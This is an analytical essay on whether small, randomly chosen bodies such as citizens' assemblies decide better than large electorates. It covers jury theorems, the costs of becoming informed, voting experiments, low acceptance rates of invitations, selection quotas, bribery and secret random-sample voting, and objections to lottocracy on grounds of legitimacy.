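In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved his jury theorem, which applies when an odd number of people vote on a question with a right answer and each has the same chance of getting it right, independently of the others. If that chance is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a group of three decides correctly by majority vote 65% of the time, and a group of 101 does so 98% of the time. Arguments that democracies decide wisely rest largely on theorems of this kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains.

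Let x be a member's edge, the amount by which his or her chance of being right exceeds one half. When edges are small, a majority of n members is right with a probability of about

Φ(2x√n),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Only x√n matters, so a body one hundredth the size needs ten times the edge. A million voters who are right 50.1% of the time choose correctly in about 98% of cases, and so do 100 people who are right 60% of the time. If the million were right 51% of the time, they would practically never choose wrongly, and a smaller body could not improve on that.

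Condorcet's jury theorem takes as given that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Condorcet himself had doubts about this, and Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues (2017), in *Ignorance and bias in collective decisions*, quote his warning that a very large assembly cannot consist of enlightened people. Downs later supplied a reason. Voters have to work to become informed, and in a large group they gain little from doing so.

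### When members have to buy their knowledge

A member who looks into a question does all the work, while everyone in the group shares the benefit. Persico (2004) shows in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* that groups therefore gather too little information.

Suppose everyone in a group wants the better of two options and values it at $1,000. Each option is equally likely to be the better one. A member can pay $50 to find out for certain which it is, and members who don't pay still have to vote, so they guess. Paying raises the chance that a member votes correctly from half to certainty. That is worth $500 times the chance that the other votes tie, so nobody pays unless a tie has at least a 10% chance.

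Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2016), in *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, calculate the equilibrium for these proportions. In a group of three, each member buys information with 89% probability, and the group is wrong less than 1% of the time. With seven members the figures are 56% and 4.5%, and with 13 they are 36% and 9%. The expected number of informed members rises from 2.7 in the group of three to 4.6 in the group of 13, but the number who guess rises faster. Once the group has more than about 60 members, nobody buys information and the group is wrong half the time.

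Kaushik Mukhopadhaya showed in 2003, with numerical examples for juries, that a larger group can decide worse in this way. How much worse depends on what uninformed members do. Guha (2016), in *Secret ballots and costly information gathering*, studies juries that vote without sharing what they know, as in Brazil today and in ancient Athens. Such juries work better when they are small, provided that inattentive jurors are as likely to be wrong as right and all jurors behave alike.

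If members do pool what they know, an oversized committee does little harm. In *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2009), committee members decide separately whether to buy a piece of evidence, and the committee then makes the best decision the combined evidence allows. The paper's main example has 100 people with a common interest in the decision. Scaled to dollars, a piece of evidence costs $1 and is right 84% of the time on its own, while a wrong decision costs each person $3,000 or $7,000, depending on the kind of mistake.

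Eleven members will buy evidence. A twelfth piece would be worth $79 to the group but only 79 cents to its buyer. In a larger committee, either 11 members buy and the rest rely on them, or members decide partly at random whether to buy, and sometimes too few do. The best committee has 12 members. Koriyama and Szentes prove that any larger committee, even in its worst equilibrium, leaves people better off than a committee two members smaller than the best size. In the example, a committee of 10 costs each person an average of $3.39 in mistakes and evidence, compared with about $2 at the best size, so too large a committee wastes at most about $1.40 per person.

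The proof assumes that the value of extra evidence falls in a particular way. This holds in the example, where some evidence is stronger than other evidence, but not when every piece is a yes or no of equal reliability. A more serious limitation is that members without evidence have no effect on the decision, like the people who write down zero in Green and Laffont's model. In a secret ballot, members without evidence would add guesses. Koriyama and Szentes also leave out the time that the other members spend sitting through the meeting.

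(If somebody could oblige members to buy evidence, the best committee in the example would have 20 members, and it would be wrong about once in 260,000 decisions instead of once in 2,200.)

### What the first bit of knowledge costs

Voters can also choose to learn only a little. In Martinelli's (2003) *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, each voter chooses an edge x at a cost of C(x), which rises ever more steeply. A voter keeps learning until the cost of a slightly larger edge exceeds its value, which is the voter's valuation times the chance that the others tie. In a large electorate that chance is tiny, so learning depends on the cost of the very first bit of knowledge.

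If C′(0), the marginal effort of acquiring the first bit of information, is above zero, voters in a large enough electorate learn nothing and the decision is a coin toss. If C′(0) is zero, they always learn something, and the result depends on C″(0), the rate at which the marginal effort then rises. When C″(0) is also zero, the majority's chance of being right approaches one as the electorate grows. When it is positive but finite, that chance approaches a value between one half and one. When it is infinite, the chance approaches one half.

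Extra voters help if x√n grows as they are added, where x is each voter's edge and n is the number of voters. If the cost of an edge is proportional to x², the added cost of a slightly larger edge is proportional to x. Then x falls in proportion to the chance of a tie, which is proportional to 1/√n, so x√n stays the same and extra voters neither help nor harm. If the cost is proportional to x³, x falls more slowly than 1/√n and extra voters help.

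The next table gives the chance that a majority is right at several costs, with a valuation of $1,000. Martinelli calculates the results for 101 and 1,001 voters in the last two rows, and the others follow from the same formulas.

| Cost of an edge of x | Cost of knowing for certain | 1 voter | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 for certainty, with nothing cheaper on offer | $50 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
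| $1,000 × x^1.5 | $354 | 94% | 65% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| $1,000 × x² | $250 | 100% | 79% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| $1,000 × x³ | $125 | 100% | 91% | 95% | 98% | 100% |

Large groups do worst in the first row, even though certainty costs the least there, because their members cannot buy a little knowledge at a low price.

One voter deciding alone does at least as well as 1,001 in every row. This assumes that the voter wants what everyone else wants, which sampling error puts in doubt. In *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada study committees whose members are paid to serve and can learn more at a rising cost. They too conclude that the committee must be small to have the best chance of being right.

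The last row is still important because it shows that ignorant voters can make up a well-informed electorate. But each voter learns very little. By Martinelli's formulas, a million voters with those costs would each be right 50.15% of the time, and the majority would be right 99.9% of the time. Each voter would spend less than a thousandth of a cent on learning, which is equivalent to less than a millisecond of attention for someone who values their time at $20 an hour.

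Koriyama and Szentes object that information usually has a fixed cost. A reader pays for the whole newspaper even if they throw it away, and a juror has to sit through the trial even if they don't listen. They summarise a later paper in which Martinelli gives each voter a different fixed cost. Large electorates still decide well if those costs range down to zero, but otherwise nobody in them learns anything. The argument about turnout similarly depended on the lowest cost of voting.

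Martinelli's best reply is that people pick up political news in the course of everyday life, so the relevant cost is that of paying a little attention. If voters get some knowledge entirely free, a large enough electorate is almost certain to be right. (Downs knew about free information too, but thought people would often not bother to take it in.)

Free information tends to come from the same few places, though, and an electorate with a tiny edge is very sensitive to shared mistakes. If a misleading headline moves two voters in every thousand from the right option to the wrong one, the million voters with an edge of 0.15 percentage points will probably choose wrongly. A shift of that size would hardly affect a body of 101 people who are right 60% of the time. This seems to be the best argument for a small, well-informed body, and it holds even if the larger electorate is not wholly ignorant.

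Martinelli's model also predicts that large elections will be extremely close, because voters stop learning when a tie becomes too unlikely. But real national elections often have margins of several percentage points. Either voters in those elections are learning for some other reason, or their votes depend on something besides their own learning.

### Leaving the decision to those who know more

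An electorate could shrink if the people who know least chose not to vote. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) shows why they might abstain even when voting is no burden and everyone wants the same outcome.

Suppose that those who vote are right 70% of the time. The better option is then usually ahead, so one more vote for it rarely changes the result. An extra vote for the worse option is about 1.5 times (the square root of 70/30) as likely to change the result. A further voter must therefore be right about 60% of the time to do as much good as harm. Someone who is right only 55% of the time would do more harm than good by voting, and should leave the decision to others.

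In equilibrium, the break-even point depends on how expert the remaining voters are. If people's chances of being right are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, everyone below about 71% abstains, and turnout in a large electorate is about 59%. The least expert voters are less likely to be right than the average person, at 75%, but McMurray proves that the group does best when they vote. The group would do worse if a law made everyone vote, because it would lose the information that abstention gives about how much a person knows.

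On this account, better-informed people already select themselves into a large voluntary vote, and a lottery that ignored expertise would lose this advantage. But McMurray assumes people have their expertise from the outset, so his model doesn't show whether they would work to acquire it. It also assumes that people recognise their own ignorance and abstain because of it, which someone who votes out of duty may not do.

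### What people do in the laboratory

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the effect of group size in an experiment with 368 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The computer assigned each group a red or blue jar, and every member had to vote on which it was. Everyone in the group earned 100 points if the majority was right. Before voting, each member could pay to draw a ball from the jar. In some sessions the ball matched the jar's colour 70% of the time, and in others it always did. Each session lasted 25 rounds, with new groups in every round. The table shows the results when a draw cost 8 points.

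| Accuracy of a ball | Group size | Members who paid, predicted | Members who paid, actual | Right decisions, predicted | Right decisions, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 100% | 58% | 78% | 65% |
| 70% | 7 | 0% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| 70% | 13 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 76% |
| 100% | 3 | 83% | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| 100% | 7 | 45% | 56% | 90% | 95% |

When the ball revealed the answer for certain, people behaved much as the theory predicts. They paid for a draw less often in larger groups, and those groups did slightly worse. When the ball was only a clue, members of larger groups kept paying, and those groups did better than smaller ones. After the cost of the draws, members earned an average of about 60 points a round in groups of three and 72 in groups of 13.

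Given how often others paid, a draw was worth about 9.5 points to a member of a group of three and 3.7 points to a member of a group of 13. Influence fell by more than half, but the share of members who paid fell only from 58% to 46%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This casts doubt on the hope that a smaller body will make people study harder simply by giving each of them more say. The result is encouraging for larger groups, but a group of 13 is far smaller than an electorate of a million, and the stakes were small, since 8 points were worth 8 cents.

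Practice made little difference. In the groups of 13, 47% of members paid in the first half of the session and 45% in the second. Bhattacharya and colleagues think that mistakes and dislike of risk together best explain the extra draws.

Elbittar and colleagues let members abstain. In their experiment in Mexico City, groups of three or seven decided by majority or by unanimity, and each member faced a randomly drawn cost of information. Members bought more information under majority rule, as the theory predicts. (Persico had found that a rule close to unanimity is a good choice only if members can get accurate information, because otherwise a member's vote so rarely matters that there is little point in learning anything.) But overall, members bought less information than predicted, and many who bought none voted anyway.

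Elbittar and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. They estimate that about 40% of participants treated a hunch as evidence, which made them less willing to pay for information and more willing to vote without it. McMurray's voters do nearly the opposite.

Other experiments confirm that people vote without knowing much. Großer and Seebauer (2016), in *The curse of uninformed voting*, let members of groups of three or seven buy an imperfect clue. Members bought it more often when they had to vote than when they could abstain, but uninformed votes were common even when voting was voluntary, and they report poor decisions under both rules. Bayer, Faravelli and Pimienta (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, ran a large internet experiment during a US presidential election. Their theory predicts that nobody votes without first getting informed, but more than 42% of participants did so.

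Random votes largely cancel out in a large electorate, but votes based on a shared hunch do not. If 42% of voters know nothing and 55% of that group vote for the worse option, the better option wins only if more than 53.6% of the other voters choose it.

Compulsory voting has mixed effects on how much voters learn. Meyer and Rentschler, in *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?*, found that requiring people to vote led them to buy more information when it was cheap. In a model from a University of Mannheim dissertation, Rohde finds that a small fine for abstaining always increases learning, but that a fine large enough to bring everyone to the polls reduces it if voting takes little effort.

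Mechtenberg and Tyran (2016) report more encouraging results in *Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice*. Their voters were better informed than the theory predicts and responded to changes in the cost of information. Participants could first sign a petition to hold a vote instead of leaving the decision to an expert. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that participants gathered more information after such a petition than when the experimenters imposed a vote. Asking for a vote does not give anyone more influence over its result, so people may study a question harder because they feel responsible for it.

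### Influence, or pay, briefing and time

Members of citizens' assemblies have far more influence than ordinary voters, but they also get briefing papers, experts to question, time set aside for the work and usually some payment.

Members of small bodies do learn about the issues put to them. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, bring its members together to discuss balanced briefing materials and hear from experts, and then survey them again. About 300 people discussed crime policy at the first one, held over a weekend in Manchester in 1994. Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell reported in 2002 that participants answered more factual questions correctly afterwards. Patrick Fournier and co-authors studied the citizens' assemblies on electoral reform in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, and found that members learned a lot about voting systems.

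Greater influence cannot explain what people learned in Manchester, because their answers did not decide anything. Members of the British Columbia assembly had influence, since their proposal went to a referendum, but they also had teachers, a daily payment and most of a year, so we cannot tell from their progress which of these mattered.

Pay and extra time can help people answer political questions correctly even when their answers affect no public decision. In 2008 Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia reported an experiment in which over 1,200 Americans answered such questions. Some earned money for correct answers and some had extra time, which raised the number of correct answers by 11% to 24%.

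An audience may also encourage people to inform themselves. In 2006, Kevin Esterling, Michael Neblo and David Lazer arranged online discussions of immigration policy between members of the US Congress and small groups of their constituents. Those invited to take part learned more about the subject, mostly by paying more attention to it outside the sessions, and people who had known little about politics gained as much as the rest. The constituents had no vote on immigration policy, but they were about to talk to someone who did, and perhaps they did not want to look foolish.

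Most of the evidence that members of small bodies learn more reflects the effect of the support they receive. Experiments that vary only their influence find a weaker and less consistent effect. Properly separating the effects of support and influence would require comparing two assemblies with the same briefing, pay and time, only one of which had the power to decide.

This changes the argument for a small body without defeating it. Organisers can afford a weekend of briefing for 1,000 people but not for a million.

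How much that help improves decisions is harder to measure. To match a million voters, 1,000 members need about 32 times the edge over chance. That is easy if the voters are right 50.1% of the time, since the members then need only 53.2%, and pointless if the voters are right 51% of the time. A test of factual knowledge does not measure how often voters or members are right. Someone can learn the size of the prison population and be no better at judging a sentencing bill, and on many questions nobody can say afterwards which option was right. Every member also gets the same briefing, so a slanted one pushes them all the same way, and drawing more members does not correct the mistake.

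## Whether a random sample can be filled, kept honest and accepted

Most people invited to a citizens' assembly decline or never reply. The earlier calculations of sampling error assumed that nobody refuses to serve.

### How few people accept

In June 2026, organisers in Connecticut chose the members of an assembly on property taxes by lot. According to Mehr Demokratie's *A millionaires' tax instead of high property taxes?*, they had sent 222,060 invitations, and 1,507 people had said they were willing to take part, or about seven for every thousand invitations.

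Other organisers have had slightly higher acceptance rates. *Invited But Not Selected* studies a Brussels transport panel, for which 377 of the 8,000 people invited (4.7%) accepted. DemocracyNext's *Notes from Vilnius' first citizens' assembly* reports 731 acceptances from 13,000 invitations, just under 6%, and puts the European average at 2–3%.

Experienced organisers allow for this. The Sortition Foundation (2025), which runs such lotteries, draws 15,000 households to fill 50 seats. Mehr Demokratie's *France draws lots again* reports that callers rang about 200,000 telephone numbers to find 150 members for a French assembly that began in September 2026. The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia invited only 5,000 people for 80 seats that year (*Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*). At the average European response rate, that would produce 100 to 150 volunteers, which leaves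 little choice in filling the seats.

A low acceptance rate does harm only if the people who accept want different things from those who refuse. Suppose 52% of the public supports X and 48% supports Y, and that 4.5% of X's supporters accept an invitation compared with 5.5% of Y's. Of 10,000 people invited, 234 supporters of X and 264 supporters of Y volunteer, so only 47% of the volunteers support X. The table shows how often a sample drawn from these volunteers would reject X.

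| Acceptance among X's supporters | Acceptance among Y's supporters | X's share of volunteers | Chance that 100 members reject X | Chance that 1,000 members reject X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 52% | 34% | 10% |
| 4.8% | 5.2% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5% | 5.5% | 47% | 73% | 97% |
| 89.5% | 90.5% | 51.7% | 37% | 14% |

A gap of 0.4 percentage points between the two acceptance rates is enough to eliminate X's majority. In the third row, drawing more members makes the problem worse, because a larger sample reproduces the volunteers' preferences more reliably. The effect depends on the ratio between the two rates, so a one-point gap distorts the sample seriously when about 5% accept and very little when about 90% do.

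### What quotas can correct

Organisers know that volunteers are not typical. Men, highly educated people and regular voters were overrepresented among the 2,004 people who registered for a Swiss assembly in 2025 (University of Zurich's *Composition*). Most organisers therefore hold a second draw among the volunteers, with quotas. For example, a panel of 40 might have to contain between 19 and 21 women.

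Quotas can make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection. Suppose half the population are graduates, and 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of ten. If the panel must have five of each, a graduate's chance is 1 in 16 and a non-graduate's is 1 in 4.

It is hard to find even one panel that meets quotas for age, gender, education and region at once. Older software added members one at a time and tried to avoid choices that would make the quotas harder to meet later. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) shows that this method left some volunteers with almost no chance of a seat.

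Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, holds a lottery among complete panels that each meet every quota. The fairest lottery gives the volunteer least likely to be chosen the highest possible chance, then does the same for the second least likely, and so on. LEXIMIN starts with a few panels and works out the fairest lottery among them, then adds panels one at a time until no other panel would make the lottery fairer. One assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so equal chances would have been 6.4% each. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03% under the older method and 2.6% under LEXIMIN.

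LEXIMIN evens out the chances of selection among people who have already volunteered. It does not help include people who did not respond to the invitation, and the quotas correct imbalances only in the characteristics they cover. If Y's supporters are more willing to volunteer than X's in every age group and at every level of education, a panel can match the census exactly on age and education and still over-represent Y's supporters.

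Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested how well panels chosen with quotas represent an opinion the quotas leave out. They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as volunteers and used LEXIMIN to draw panels from them. Panels with demographic quotas matched the respondents' views on climate change no better than a plain random draw did. Adding a quota for party hardly helped, but a quota for climate concern itself helped a great deal. The study compared the panels with the survey respondents, not with the British public, so it does not measure how unusual volunteers are. It does suggest that demographic quotas would do little to correct a pool of volunteers who are unusually concerned about the climate.

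Organisers could set quotas for opinions too, but they would need to know how common each opinion is among the public. If they knew exactly how many people support a proposal, they would not need a sample to find out. Opinion quotas make more sense for an assembly whose members are likely to change their minds, because they can balance the views members start with.

Quotas also give people a reason to lie. A graduate in the earlier example who claims not to be one raises their chance of a seat from 1 in 16 to almost 1 in 4. Under LEXIMIN, some volunteers can guarantee themselves a seat this way, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024). *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) instead gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen.

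A panel that is balanced when drawn may not stay balanced. The organisers of Connecticut's property tax assembly made up 40 groups of 110 people, and the state lottery chose one by drawing a numbered ball (Knapton's *Connecticut Lottery selects members for property tax assembly* (2026)). The final assembly had 103 members, of whom 57.3% were Democrats, against a target of 46.4%, and 58.3% were women, against a target of 51.5% (Connecticut Conference of Municipalities' *CT Citizens' Assembly — Final Participants* (2026)).

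Mehr Demokratie attributes the imbalance to withdrawals, but withdrawals alone cannot explain it. A balanced group of 110 would have contained about 51 Democrats, and the final assembly had 59. Either the organisers replaced some of the people who withdrew, mostly with Democrats, or the group was unbalanced from the start.

The members had decided that recommendations needed a two-thirds majority, so the Democrats could not have passed any of the ten on their own. A rule like this makes a skewed sample less dangerous but also makes it easier for a minority to block a change that most people want.

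### Paying people or obliging them to serve

Good support seems to keep people coming once they have agreed to serve. Members of the French convention on the end of life met for 27 days over nine weekends. They received a stipend, and the organisers paid for travel, accommodation, food and childcare. Only one of the 185 members dropped out, because of work (Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Citizens' Convention in France 2022–2023*).

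But all of these people had already volunteered, so their persistence isn't evidence that money persuades others to accept. Payment could also replace one imbalance with another, since $100 a day means more to a cleaner than to a surgeon. After observing two French conventions, Pénigaud de Mourgues writes in *The Oasis and the Mirage* that it is unclear whether organisers can ever overcome self-selection.

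Compulsory service, as on a jury, tackles the problem more directly, because courts can punish people who ignore a summons. If about 90% of those drawn for a sample served, a gap of one percentage point between the two sides' rates of service would leave X with 51.7% support, as in the last row of the table. But courts excuse people for whom serving would be a hardship, even though most trials take up much less of a juror's time than 27 days. If carers and the self-employed were excused from a sample in the same way, and 85% of X's supporters served compared with 95% of Y's, X would lose its majority again.

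Compulsion also brings in people who don't want to take part. In *Random-Sample Voting*, the cryptographer David Chaum (2022) expects more of them to vote at random if the law forces them to participate than if they are paid. Random votes matter more in a sample of 100 than in a large electorate.

Asking less of people might work better than either. In Chaum's scheme, members vote online from home, and he expects most to take part because each vote has so much influence. This is a prediction, and the laboratory evidence that people respond weakly to influence counts against it.

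### The price of a small body

Suppose again that 52% of a million voters support X and somebody wants to buy the result for Y. They would have to change 20,001 votes in a full vote, 41 in a sample of 2,000 that divides the same way, and three in an assembly of 100 that does too. At $10,000 a vote, that would cost about $200 million, $410,000 and $30,000 respectively.

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero wants randomly chosen legislators to serve for three years on about $100,000 a year. *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024) expects that they and their relatives would receive bribes in the form of gifts, investment tips and promises of comfortable jobs afterwards. Elected politicians face the same temptations, but those who want another term have to worry about how accepting them would look to voters.

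The people who run an assembly can also influence it. Pénigaud de Mourgues found members very compliant towards the organisers, and he describes the facilitators as the real "masterminds" of the discussions, with few checks on them. Connecticut tried to avoid this by handing control to the members. At their first meeting they voted 89 to eight to run their own procedures, and they drafted the recommendations themselves.

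### Voting in secret by an anonymous sample

Chaum's system protects members by hiding who they are. Before the vote, the election authority shuffles the list of voters and publishes the new order in encrypted form, so the order can no longer be changed. On a date announced in advance, unpredictable data from a blockchain (a public digital record that nobody controls) determine which positions on the hidden list receive ballots. The authority cannot choose the members, and anyone can check this later.

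Each member receives a postal ballot with one code for yes and another for no, and votes by entering one of them online. A public website lists the codes used, so members can check that their own is there, but nobody else can tell from the list whether they voted yes or no.

A member could still show the ballot to a buyer. To prevent this, Chaum lets any eligible voter request a decoy ballot, which looks exactly like a real one but does not count. If nine out of ten ballots on sale are decoys, a buyer who pays $1,000 for each ballot spends $10,000 on every one that counts. The organisers have to keep enough decoys available to hold the price buyers offer below what would tempt real members.

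According to Chaum, the Council of Europe has used the technology, including decoys, in a binding election. In *Alethea*, Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2018) warn that altering a few votes in a small sample can change the result. They present the first protocol for random-sample voting that lets people verify the whole process without giving members a way to prove how they voted.

Someone can pay for a result even when votes are secret. After the vote, Chaum's system reveals the list of members so that people can check the draw. A company could promise beforehand to pay every member $1,000 if X wins. In a sample of 2,000, each member has about a 1 in 56 chance of deciding the result if the others vote as if by coin toss, so voting for X raises each member's expected payment by about $18. The company would pay $2 million if X won. Giving a million voters the same incentive would take a promise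 of about $22,000 each, or $22 billion in total. In Chaum's optional alternative, randomly chosen verifiers check the members' identities and the names never become public, which would make such a scheme much harder to carry out.

Anonymity also prevents members from meeting, and most of the evidence that members of small bodies learn comes from groups that meet. Chaum expects his members to research the question on the web instead. They would have no facilitator to steer them, but they would be exposed to the same advertising and slanted news as everyone else.

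### An equal chance and an equal say

Even an honest sample excludes almost everybody from the decision. Guerrero would accept that for the sake of better laws. He wants to replace the elected legislature with about 20 randomly chosen bodies, each responsible for one area of policy. *Alexander Guerrero* (2014) summarises his argument that their members would have more time to learn than politicians who must cover every subject, travel constantly and raise money. He also argues that they would resemble the population over the long run.

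Claudio López-Guerra's enfranchisement lottery would keep elections but choose the voters at random. Those chosen would prepare for the election, for instance by studying the candidates together, and only they could vote. In *The enfranchisement lottery* (2011), López-Guerra concluded that universal suffrage was still better on balance, because people are more likely to see it as fair and political stability depends on that. But in *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* (2021), he argued that, at least in some circumstances, no rival system had been shown to be better than the lottery.

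The political theorists Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati reject the whole approach in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), which Pénigaud de Mourgues reviews. They argue that an equal chance of ruling is not political equality, because a lottery only gives everyone the same tiny chance to impose decisions on everyone else. In an election, they say, all citizens exercise power together by choosing between parties and programmes, and this limits what the winners can do.

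When a random sample of 2,000 decides for a million people, everyone has the same chance of being drawn, but after the draw those 2,000 share all the influence and the other 998,000 have none.

López-Guerra does not think choosing voters by lot makes anyone inferior. He compares these voters to people in an imagined society who are picked at random to live like billionaires for 24 hours. Nobody would come to look up to them, since they would soon be ordinary again and anyone could be next.

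This is more convincing when people get a turn more often. If a country of a million people held ten votes a year with samples of 2,000, the average person would serve about once in 50 years. In a country of 100 million also holding ten votes a year, but with samples of 20,000, only about one person in nine would ever serve. If a country of 50 million held three assemblies of 150 members a year, only about one person in 1,900 would ever serve, so the prospect of being chosen next time would offer little comfort.

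Ordinary elections do not give people equal influence either. In the 2008 US presidential election, voters in a few states were at least a hundred times as likely to decide the result as voters in some others. People in safe states may remain at that disadvantage for decades, whereas each new lottery gives everyone a new chance of being selected.

Lafont's other main objection is that everyone outside the sample must "blindly defer" to it. *Lafont argues that normal people cannot be trusted with power* (2024) quotes an interview in which she says citizens "have no formal tools of holding them accountable". In her view, citizens owe the sample no such deference because they never authorised it and cannot remove it.

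One reply is that the public can be kept informed. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) suggests pairing a randomly chosen chamber with an elected one, so that bills receive public scrutiny before they become law. That would also restore some control, as long as the elected chamber could reject the other's bills. But Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes political deference from informational deference. Publicity alone can reduce only informational deference, because people who can watch every session still have no way to change the outcome.

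Pénigaud de Mourgues replies that a sample would have no authority unless the public consented to it, so its members would have to explain themselves. His own observations give some reason to doubt that this would work. Most members of the French climate convention said they represented only themselves or people like them, and they ended up distrusting the general public even more than they distrusted the government. Members also often struggled to explain why they had changed their minds.

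Lafont and Urbinati also argue that a sample cannot both mirror the public and improve on its opinions. Pénigaud de Mourgues points out that people expect both from elected representatives too. The two aims are compatible if the sample shows what the public would want after studying the question, but the rest of the public has not studied it. A sample is most useful when learning changes its members' minds, but that is also when other people are most likely to disagree with its decision.

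Another objection is John Stuart Mill's view that people with nothing to do for their country would stop caring about it. López-Guerra knows of no evidence for this and suggests, also without evidence, that people who cannot vote might become more active in other ways. The objection is awkward for supporters of sampling because much of the saving comes from letting most people ignore the question. If they also stop reading about politics, they will be less prepared when the lottery picks them and less able to notice when a sample has gone wrong.

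Lafont and Urbinati would let citizens propose laws, have a random sample select and revise the proposals, and then put them to a vote of the whole public. Everyone would keep a vote, but each vote would again have only a minute chance of changing the result. Voters might at least need less time to inform themselves, since they could read a page of the sample's reasons instead of studying a pension reform.

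### Whether the public accepts the result

People are more willing to accept an assembly's decision if they see its members as similar to themselves. Kalayci and colleagues cite this 2020 finding by Pow, van Dijk and Marien. They also cite experiments by Germann and by Paulis and co-authors in which an unbalanced panel could reduce support, though the size of the effect varied between studies and between groups of people.

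In their own survey, 576 people in the UK repeatedly chose which of two imaginary members of a climate assembly would represent them better. Sharing the respondent's party mattered most, followed by sharing their level of concern about the climate. Both mattered more than age, gender, education and every other demographic characteristic. An assembly balanced by age but with too many Democrats could therefore have trouble winning over Republicans.

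None of this shows how people would react if a sample had the final word. Pénigaud de Mourgues says that nobody knows, and that only experiments could settle it. In the best-known successes, Irish assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion, but the whole electorate approved each change in a referendum. These cases are good evidence that voters will listen to a random sample, but hardly any evidence that they would accept its decision without a referendum.

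Governments usually treat assemblies as advisers. In Ireland the government may reject a recommendation but has to say why (Institute for Government). The organisers in Connecticut have been promised a hearing, but the legislature has no duty to act. One member, Elliot Weller, doubted that anyone in the assembly expected all ten proposals to pass.

France has the most detailed record. Its climate convention made 149 recommendations in 2020. *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) finds that the government carried out 20% of them in full and another 51% in modified form. The government preferred incentives to regulation and was more likely to adopt detailed proposals. Some of the resulting policies did not last. By 2025 the government was retreating from low-emission zones, and its support for home insulation had become uncertain,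 according to Laurence Tubiana, who co-chaired the convention.

The convention on the end of life also had an effect, but elected politicians controlled the timing. About three-quarters of its members favoured some form of assisted dying, and the government introduced a bill in April 2024. The bill lapsed two months later when President Macron dissolved the National Assembly, and it did not return to parliament's agenda until January 2025 (*Draft law on assisted dying after citizens' assembly*).

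An advisory assembly is easier to accept than a binding one and less worth bribing, but its members have less reason to study. Suppose the other members of a binding 150-seat assembly vote as if by coin toss. Research that was certain to reverse a mistaken vote would then be worth about $65 to a member who values the right decision at $1,000. If the assembly is advisory and only one in five of its recommendations becomes policy, the same research is worth about $13.
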